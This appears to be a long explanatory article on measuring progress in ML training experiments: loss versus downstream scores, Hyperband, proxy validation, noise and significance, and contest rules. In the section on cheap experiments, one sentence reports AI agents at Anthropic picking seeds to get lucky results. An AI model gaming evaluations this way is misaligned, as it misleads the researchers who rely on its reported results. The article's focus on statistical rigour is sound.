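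According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki favours pretraining loss because it reduces a broad range of abilities to one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, can be an early sign of abilities nobody has yet thought to test, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan concedes that loss also has an advantage over another popular measure, the amount of computation used in training, because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Those improvements have been so rapid that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which several American laws begin to treat a model as a frontier model.

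Kaplan's summary, which Faisal quotes, is that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well will probably be quite capable, but one that predicts it less well may turn out stronger after post-training. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

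The early warning has limits too. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can tell from the loss that something new is likely, but still has to run tests to find out what it is.

### How much progress happens at a fixed loss

A few pairs of models show that loss and ability can diverge, but not how much of the progress in ability is not reflected in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He included every reasoning model with a public base model and a score on Epoch AI's index, except one that was too large for his machine. The remaining 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

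He measured every base model's perplexity on text published after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear equation:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained over the same period, so roughly half of the pace remained with perplexity held constant. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

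The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). Ivanov reached nearly the same result with three different mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve. Single datasets agreed with each other less well than the mixtures did, which is a reason to score models on several kinds of text.

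The estimate rests on only 19 models, and it uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, from reinforcement learning to training on other models' outputs. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a real limit, because companies would then put all their effort into post-training. If the estimate is right, about half of the possible gains lie outside the experiments of a team that steers only by loss.

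### Two models with the same loss under controlled conditions

The models in Kaplan's table differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether models with equal loss are equally good when nothing else is deliberately varied. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) examined this using simplified datasets on which a model can reach the lowest statistically possible loss. The study looked for models that had all reached this loss but performed differently on downstream tasks, the tasks a pretrained model is later used for.

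They found three ways to produce such models: continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, making the model larger, and changing the training algorithm. Among models with the same minimal loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, did better downstream. Real language models do not reach the lowest possible loss on real text, so the experiments show that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice.

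*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports a related effect in real models. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, performed over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. The extra pretraining had kept improving the base model, but it had also made the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so fine-tuning did more damage.

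Together the studies suggest a mechanism. Loss measures a model as it is at the end of pretraining, but post-training then changes its parameters, and the loss contains no information about how well the model will withstand the change. Springer's result also qualifies Kaplan's lower bound, since the model that had trained for longer ended up worse, though the difference was small and the model was tiny compared with those of the leading companies.

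### When to steer by loss and when to test downstream

A team can steer by loss when the change affects only pretraining, both versions predict the same held-out text in bits per byte, and the post-training that follows will stay the same. Changes to the optimizer, the layers or the batch size at a fixed budget usually qualify. Downstream tests, run on models that have been through the intended post-training, should decide in these cases:

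- The change concerns post-training itself. The base model's loss cannot move, so it offers no guidance.
- The change alters the mixture of training data. More code in training will lower the loss on code, even if the finished model gets worse at something else.
- The change extends pretraining well beyond the usual length, as in the OLMo-1B experiment.
- The change replaces the training objective. A model that learns by some other method than predicting the next token may have a poor loss and still be useful.
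- The improvement in loss is small and the downstream benefit is supposed to be large, or the other way round. Karpathy's change of batch size in nanochat, which made the loss slightly worse and the CORE score better, belongs here.

A team can check this rule by comparing its recent finished models in pairs and counting how often the one with the lower loss also did better downstream. 机器之心 reports both a loss and an index score for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher index score. The exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). Later models tend to be better at everything, so some of this agreement would appear even if loss were a weak guide.

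Among the four OpenAI models in the table, five pairs have different losses, and in two of those pairs the model with the lower loss has the lower score. The OpenAI models went through very different post-training, while the seven Claude models came out within six months of each other. If lower loss goes with a lower score about as often in a team's own models as in OpenAI's, the team should post-train its best few candidates before choosing among them.

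## Getting a verdict early and cheaply

Whatever metric a team uses, it has to pay for the training run that produces it, and a full run of a large model can take weeks. Teams save money in four main ways: they give every run the same short time budget, stop unpromising runs early, predict a run's final result from its early results, or test the idea on a small model. Each method replaces the full run with a proxy, and the idea that does best on the proxy may not do best in a full run.

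Autoresearch uses a small model and gives every change the same five-minute budget. This makes the compute needed for a night's search predictable, but the agent spends as long on a poor change as on a promising one.

### Successive halving

Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar proposed for tuning hyperparameters in 2015, trains many configurations (sets of hyperparameter values) briefly, discards the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats until one is left. The original version discarded half each time, but *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping only a third or a quarter.

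Suppose there are 81 configurations, the program keeps the best third after each round, and a full run takes 81 units of training, where a unit might be one pass through the data:

| Round | Configurations | Units for each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 81 × 81 = 6,561 for training every configuration fully. If the program saves each model and resumes it in the next round, it does only the extra training in each round, and the total falls to 297.

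The method works only if early results predict late ones. According to Li and colleagues, a program can be sure which of two configurations is better once each loss is close enough to its final value, meaning within half the gap between the two final losses. If the final losses are 0.970 and 0.980, each loss must be within 0.005 of its final value. Configurations therefore need longer runs when their final losses are close or their loss curves settle slowly. Nobody knows the final losses in advance.

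Successive halving works worst for configurations that start slowly. One with a long warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, might rank 50th after one unit of training and first after 81, but the method would drop it in the first round.

### How Hyperband hedges

Anyone who uses successive halving has to choose between training many configurations briefly and training a few for longer. Hyperband tries several compromises, called brackets, and returns the best result from any of them. Li and colleagues give this example, again with a maximum of 81 units per configuration:

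| Configurations at the start | Units for each in the first round | Rounds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 | 405 |

The last bracket never stops a run early, so a slow starter has a fair chance there. Together the brackets try 128 configurations for 1,701 units. (The paper's general formula starts the middle three with 34, 15 and 8 configurations, which raises the total to about 1,900.)

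Each bracket draws new configurations at random, so Hyperband does not return to a slow starter that the first bracket dropped. It only guarantees that part of the budget goes to longer runs. *DEHB* (2021), which refines the method, notes that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, but that it learns nothing from the configurations it has already tried, so other methods can overtake it in long searches.

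When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the bracket that started with 27 configurations did best, and Hyperband nearly matched it. On three harder image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. On two of those, repeating the most aggressive bracket worked even better than Hyperband, which suggests that configurations that did poorly early in training were rarely worth training longer.

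### Predicting the rest of the curve

Successive halving compares runs by their current scores, while learning-curve extrapolation compares them by their predicted final scores. Older versions of extrapolation fit standard curve shapes to the loss so far. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models could do better by also reading a run's settings, description and code. The test covered 682 real runs, and each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. A skill score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant it was perfect.

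On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve fitter 0.62, so both removed nearly two thirds of the error. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the language model scored 0.43 and the curve fitter 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, although avoiding those runs is one of the main reasons to forecast.

In another set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point identified the better run in 46% of 36 pairs, about what chance would give. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and ordered all 36 pairs correctly. A change to the end of the learning-rate schedule also has no effect early in training, so successive halving would choose between such candidates almost at random.

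In a pilot on pretraining runs, the researchers continued only the run in each group that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. The gap between that run's final loss and the best in its group was at most 1% of the group's range. The method used 34% to 43% less training than continuing the runs that were ahead at that point would have needed.

An agent can also predict results before any training starts. In *MLE-World* (2026), the agent predicts the errors, logs and scores of several candidate programs and uses these predictions to choose one to run. Random variation between runs limits how accurate such predictions can be. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models judge experiments, estimated that limit by running 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds.

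Some checks need no training. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that supervise a reinforcement learning run in progress. Before a proposed change uses any GPU time, the agents test what they can on CPUs. For example, they can apply a new reward rule to stored answers that the old rule misjudged. In one run, 131 initial ideas led to 20 deployed plans. Because the agents judge a change by comparing the run with its own earlier state, they cannot easily separate the effect of the change from progress the run would have made anyway.

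### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) measured how a model's best settings change with its width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. Widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 shifted its best learning rate by about a factor of ten.

A small example explains why. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n units, and each unit adds the product of its input weight and its output weight to the network's output. One training step changes each output weight in proportion to the matching input weight, so the output changes in proportion to the sum of the squares of the n input weights. Each square is around 1, so the change is about 32 times as large at a width of 8,192 as at 256. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would control this, but other layers, such as the one that represents the input words, would then barely learn.

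The solution is to scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate by its own power of the width, so that one step has about the same effect on every layer at any width. In the example, dividing the output layer's learning rate by n cancels the growth. Tuning then takes three steps, a procedure called μTransfer:

1. Set up the large model with this scaling.
2. Tune a narrower or shallower copy of it.
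3. Use the copy's best settings in the large model.

The researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter version of GPT-3 and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 with GPT-3's original settings, though the two runs also differed in their attention mechanism and numerical precision. In translation tests, copying settings without the scaling made training diverge, meaning that the loss grew uncontrollably.

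μTransfer does not work well for settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. The copy also has to be big enough. The researchers suggest a width of at least 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps. Finally, the method transfers settings for a design that the team has already chosen, and it does not show whether a new design that helps the small model will help the large one.

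### Improvements that do not carry over

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase used for the test. The inventors of 12 techniques were asked to check the new versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that they were correct. The study shows that a gain can depend on the codebase, but it did not vary the scale much.

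Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and two model sizes. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks instead of by loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two of 19 modifications clearly beat the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of the two, HybridNorm, diverged with all three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The seven other promising changes they retested all still beat the baseline at the larger size, but their ranking was very different.

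Small models can sometimes reveal problems that normally appear only in large ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced two known kinds of instability in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedies developed for large models worked there too. It also predicted the learning rate at which a larger model would become unstable, based on how one warning sign grew with model size, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. A team can therefore check for such instabilities by deliberately stressing a small model before paying for a large run.

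Changes that help only at scale are harder to find. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided the computation a baseline needs to reach a given loss by the computation a modified model needs. A value below 1 means that the change makes training less efficient. Sparse attention, which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones, scored 0.52 in a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.96 at 110 million. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the finished model runs, rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Autoresearch's model is about the size of the smaller one, so its loop would probably have rejected both changes. The study stopped before either score reached 1, so it shows that the scores rose with model size but not whether either change would eventually make training more efficient.

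Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same pattern in the Transformer. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate to a gap of about 350 times at 2023 training budgets, though from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They warn that some algorithms might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, and that limits on computation could keep researchers from discovering them.

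*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Barnett estimated the computation behind the papers that introduced 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100 GPUs. The first Transformer paper used one machine with eight older GPUs. But Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. So proposing a good idea may take little compute, even if it takes large runs to find out how good it is.

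Research agents may not recheck their settings when they move to a new scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent found that mixup, a technique that blends training images, made a small image classifier 0.68 percentage points worse. With a larger model and a harder dataset, mixup made the classifier 0.77 points better. The agent kept its old settings until a human prompted it to recheck them.

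*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) tries to teach agents this kind of transfer directly. In training, its agent uses the results of low-compute experiments to choose settings for medium-compute ones. It is then tested on using medium-compute results to choose settings for high-compute experiments.

### Validating a proxy

Before trusting a cheap test, a team can measure how well its ranking agrees with that of full runs. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

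ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of changes, and d is the difference between a change's rank in the cheap test and its rank in the full one. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. The seven promising changes that completed both sizes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* serve as an example:

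| Modification | Rank at 1.2 billion parameters | Rank at 3 billion | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| QK-Norm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sandwich Norm | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| ReLU² | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Selective Attention | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 80, so ρ = 1 − 480 ÷ 336 = −0.43. The paper gives −0.27, but with seven changes neither value is distinguishable from zero. Adding the baseline and two clearly harmful changes, which ranked eighth, ninth and tenth at both sizes, raises ρ to 0.52. The smaller model's results identified the bad changes but not the best of the good ones. To be sure of keeping the eventual winner, a team would have had to promote six of the seven.

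A team can check its own proxy as follows:

1. Choose 10 to 20 changes of the kind the search will propose, including some that the cheap test rejected. Otherwise the team will never find out what the test wrongly throws away.
2. Run the baseline and every change both ways, and repeat the baseline with several seeds to see how far scores move by chance.
3. Compute ρ for the whole sample and again for the better half. With ten changes, a value below about 0.65 could easily be luck, and with twenty, a value below about 0.45.
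4. Count how many of the cheap test's leaders must go forward for the full-scale winner to be among them, and promote at least that many in future.
5. Record the model size, data and length of training for which the result holds, and repeat the check when any of them changes.

A full nanochat run takes 1.8 hours on eight GPUs and costs about $43, so checking ten changes costs about $430. Testing all 700 of the agent's changes this way would have cost about $30,000. Karpathy tested the successful changes on the larger model only as a group, so the result does not show which of them helped there.

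A team that cannot do ten full runs can instead test the sample at three or four increasing sizes. If a change's advantage shrinks at every step, it will probably disappear at full scale. A change that starts slightly behind but keeps gaining may deserve a larger run.

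## Deciding whether a difference is real

Repeating a baseline with several seeds, as in the proxy check above, gives the noise floor, the size of difference that appears between identical setups by chance. A gain smaller than that may be no gain at all. Chance enters in six main ways:

- The seed has a measurable effect even on the small autoresearch model. *AutoScientists* (2026), which tests a team of cooperating agents on that task, reran five configurations with new seeds and estimated a standard deviation of about 0.0007 bits per byte.
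- The order of the training data usually changes with the seed too, and a model that sees the same text in a different order ends up slightly different.
- Hardware adds variation even when the seed is fixed, because GPUs add up numbers in parallel and the rounding depends on the order. In a timed run, a busier machine also fits in fewer adjustments.
- Test-set size matters because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked.
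- Sampling of answers means that a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a question once and fail it the next time.
- The machine an agent runs on may have too little memory or be too slow for the agent's approach to work.

Which of these matters most depends on the metric. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Jordan (2024) explains in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the contest measures this loss on more than ten million tokens, so nearly all the remaining noise comes from training. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

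### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if someone drew a new set of questions. For a benchmark that marks each item right or wrong, it depends only on the share of items solved, p, and the number of items, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose an old model solves 350 of 500 items, or 70%, and a new one solves 365, or 73%. The standard errors are 2.05 and 1.99 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or about 2.9 points. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only 5% of the time. The 3-point gain is barely more than one standard error, so it is not significant.

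This calculation treats the scores as if they came from two different exams. In fact both models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired comparison, item by item. Suppose that both models solve 325 items, neither solves 110, only the new one solves 40 and only the old one solves 25. The uncertainty now comes from the 65 items on which they disagree:

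standard error = √((40 + 25) ÷ 500 − 0.03²) ÷ √500 = 1.6 points

The gain is now 1.87 standard errors, much closer to the threshold but still short of it. Equally good models would show a gap this large about 6% of the time. A team can do this calculation only if it saved the result for every item.

If the new model really is 3 points better, a 500-item test would find a statistically significant difference only about 46% of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 1,100 items. Miller gets 969 from slightly different assumptions and suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark.

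When only the percentages are available, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. For a score of 70% on 500 items, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4 points to be distinguishable from noise.

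A team can reduce the noise further by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that random variation in the answers typically adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, a gap must be about 11 points to count as real without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Averaging does not reduce the noise from the choice of questions, so collecting more answers per question eventually stops helping.

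Standard errors come out too small when related items are treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller found that treating each passage as a group raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so 500 questions with ten answers each are not 5,000 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A gap that looks like two standard errors would then be about one. The methods for avoiding such mistakes are old, and *evalci* (2026) packages them in a library for language-model evaluations.

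A correct paired test shows only whether two particular trained models differ. It does not show that a change to the training recipe caused the difference, because changing only the seed might have produced a similar gap. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one question-answering benchmark, more pairs passed the significance threshold than the test would predict for equally good models. To judge a recipe, a team needs to train each version with several seeds, however large the benchmark is.

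### Noise in agent benchmarks

Agents take many steps, so a small early difference can send two attempts at the same task in different directions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One combination averaged 31.4%, with individual runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. A researcher could therefore have measured a gain of 3.6 points between two runs of that combination without changing anything.

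Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied when they set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The variation remained because the software that serves the model rounds and groups its calculations differently from run to run. The setting also changed what they were measuring, and the combination that had averaged 31.4% fell to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what is measured.

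The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than when each task was strictly held to its recommended memory and processing power. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and differences in score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages.

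Repeating the benchmark on the same machine would not remove this difference, because it would be present in every run. Both versions have to run under the same limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that when the benchmark's developers revised 28 tasks, some of the largest gains came from tasks that had failed because of mismatched resources. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the engineer who wrote Anthropic's study with the method for calibrating resources.

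Many agent benchmarks are also small. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three component benchmarks with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and three attempts at each task. The 66-task benchmark is Terminal-Bench 4.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025) now lists a top score of 71.2% on it and two scores of 65.8%, a lead of three or four tasks. With one attempt per task and no pairing, the standard error of that lead would be about 8 points. Pairing and repeated attempts would reduce the error, but the list gives only the percentages.

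### The best of many noisy results

The tests so far assume that a team compares two versions it chose in advance. A search compares many versions and keeps the best, which favours lucky runs. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, the best score is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline's true average. This would look like a gain of about 0.005 bits per byte, even though nothing had improved. The expected false gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten changes to 3.1 for 700.

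A loop like autoresearch, which keeps every change that beats the best score so far, accumulates these false gains. The first useless change beats the baseline's score half the time. The second has to beat both earlier scores, which happens a third of the time. For the third, the chance is a quarter, and so on. Over 100 useless changes, the loop keeps about four and logs each as an improvement.

The lucky record can then make the loop reject real improvements. Suppose the recorded best loss is 0.005 lower than the code's true average, and the next change truly lowers the loss by 0.003. The new run beats the record only if noise lowers its loss by another 0.002, a full standard deviation. That happens about 16% of the time, and otherwise the loop rejects the change.

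*AutoScientists* calls wrongly promoting a version "champion pollution", because every later experiment builds on that version and competes with its score. A lucky run can also lead to a harmful change being kept in the code. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps the speedrun model needs. In one thorough round of pruning, an agent removed harmful components and retuned some settings, which lowered its record by about 20 steps.

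Noise cannot explain the overall result in autoresearch. With a standard deviation of 0.0007 across seeds, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to improve the score by about 0.0018. Karpathy's overnight run improved it by 0.0282, about sixteen times as much. Some of the smaller changes the run kept may still have done nothing.

### Reruns, margins and averages

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds. The winning score is biased upward because the search selected it for being high, and the reruns don't have this bias. A team should therefore report the average of the reruns and leave out the original run.

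*AutoScientists* combines reruns with a margin. It accepts a change at once if the gain exceeds two standard deviations, reruns it with a second seed if the gain is smaller, and then accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. To estimate the standard deviation without spending extra runs, it uses the pairs of scores that these reruns produce:

standard deviation = √(sum of d² ÷ 2n)

Here d is the difference between the two scores of one version and n is the number of pairs. The rule is lenient: if the current best has an accurate score, a useless change passes about 26% of the time, compared with 50% when the loop keeps any change that scores higher. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The framework first measures the seed noise, then reruns the agent's best result on new seeds and credits the gain only if the rerun beats the baseline by at least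 two noise units. The design must also meet its safety constraint on every seed.

A margin of two standard deviations is not enough on its own in a long search, since two or three of 100 useless changes would clear it by luck. Averaging helps more, because the standard error of an average of k runs is the seed deviation divided by √k. To detect a true gain g 80% of the time at the usual threshold, a team needs about this many runs of each version:

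k = 2 × (2.8 × seed deviation ÷ g)²

| True gain (bits per byte) | Runs of each version, seed deviation 0.002 | Runs of each version, seed deviation 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 8 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. This assumes that the team already knows the standard deviation across seeds. If the team has to estimate it from the same few scores, it needs more runs.

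The noise estimate also has to measure variation in the thing being compared. *AutoScientists* tested whether its agents did better when they could reorganise their teams during a search. The full system scored 0.9777 and a version with fixed teams scored 0.9794, where lower is better, and the paper reports that this gap is larger than two seed deviations. But seed deviations measure variation between single training runs. Each of these scores comes from a whole search, and searches vary more. Three searches by the full system ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one did slightly worse than the fixed-team version.

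A team can test its whole procedure by running it on two sets of results from identical code. If the procedure often finds a difference, the noise estimate is too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such a null test, and the method it adapts also included positive controls, which are cases where a real effect is known to exist.

### Published gains that disappeared

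Between 2018 and 2021, several groups repeated published comparisons more carefully, and many of the claimed gains shrank or vanished. Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times with the same settings and different seeds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018). They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference between them was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). Many papers at the time averaged five runs or fewer.

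For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran several leading algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, where papers usually reported only a handful of runs. Some conclusions drawn from single average scores did not hold up once the researchers included the uncertainty, and they recommended reporting intervals instead.

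Poorly tuned baselines caused many of the misleading results in other cases. Researchers tend to spend weeks tuning their own method and then compare it with an older one at its default settings, so the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. Running more seeds does not help, because every run of the baseline uses the same bad settings.

- Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven designs of an image generator called a GAN the same large tuning budget. They found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the version from the original 2014 paper.
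- Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, for *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. It reached a perplexity of 58.3 on a standard test. Two newer designs of similar size had published scores of 65.4 and 64.0, both worse.
- Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined methods that teach a model which images are similar. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. With 50 rounds of automatic tuning for each method and ten final runs, the improvements over time were marginal at best.

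Uneven tuning can still create a false gain or hide a real one. In a post that Backlist reproduces, a speedrun contributor describes how better settings alone cut the number of steps that Muon, the contest's standard optimizer, needs from 3,325 to 3,250. That saving of 75 steps is larger than the 60 steps by which Prime Intellect's best agent beat the human record it was competing with. Prime Intellect also noticed that its agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and it suspects that they dropped some good ideas as a result.

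Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied how to compare methods fairly with less compute. Ideally, a team would tune every method afresh for every run, but this takes a great deal of compute. The researchers found that a less demanding procedure comes closer to this ideal if the team varies as many other things as possible between runs, such as the data sample and the starting parameters. The procedure cut the compute needed by a factor of 51.

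### Why cheap experiments can cure the problem

All these remedies require more runs, so they suit experiments that take little compute. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on eight H100 GPUs. Jordan requires enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Otherwise people could resubmit the same code until they got a lucky seed. Agents at Anthropic have picked seeds in a similar way.

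Under this rule, an entrant who does more runs can submit a slightly faster program, because the average loss doesn't have to be as low. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0014 nats, the average must be about 3.2785 or lower to pass with eight runs, while about 3.2794 is enough with 32. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) tested ideas with one run each and then ran the promising one eight times, against a noise floor of about 0.0014 nats. The resulting record was 81.2 seconds. At $3 per GPU hour, one such run costs about 54 cents and eight cost a little over $4.

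OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with evidence at p < 0.01, according to Mintlify's *record submissions*. Entrants had to train the best small language model they could within ten minutes on eight GPUs, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions. The best of 2,000 useless changes would be expected to look about 3.4 standard deviations better by chance, so a simple "better than the leader" rule would have rewarded luck. OpenAI also reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard.

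Rules like these reduce the effect of luck only on the measurement they cover. The organiser of another speedrun, on Hugging Face, reran each entry three times with fresh seeds to confirm its accuracy. A commenter pointed out that the contest ranks entries by time, so taking the fastest of the three runs would let luck affect the ranking. The organiser replied that the record is the average of the three runs.

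A significance rule also does not account for attempts that nobody submits. METR (2026) counted 77 speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, and noted that this history omits failed ideas. If contributors privately test 100 versions whose true loss is exactly at the target, about one will pass at p < 0.01. A contest can guard against this by rerunning the winning code with new seeds.

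Repeating runs gets more expensive as experiments grow. Sixteen runs of each version in autoresearch cost $8, while the same number with nanochat's full model would cost almost $1,400. The problem is worse when the experiment tests a research agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer loop changes an agent's software and evaluates each version by having it run its own search. Both the search and the scoring of its results are noisy, and one misleading comparison can send the outer loop in the wrong direction. After 50 steps, one evolved agent seemed to improve other agents more efficiently than the version people had built. Confirming this would have meant repeating the whole process with more seeds and fully testing each final agent, which the researchers judged too expensive.

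## Using the same test many times

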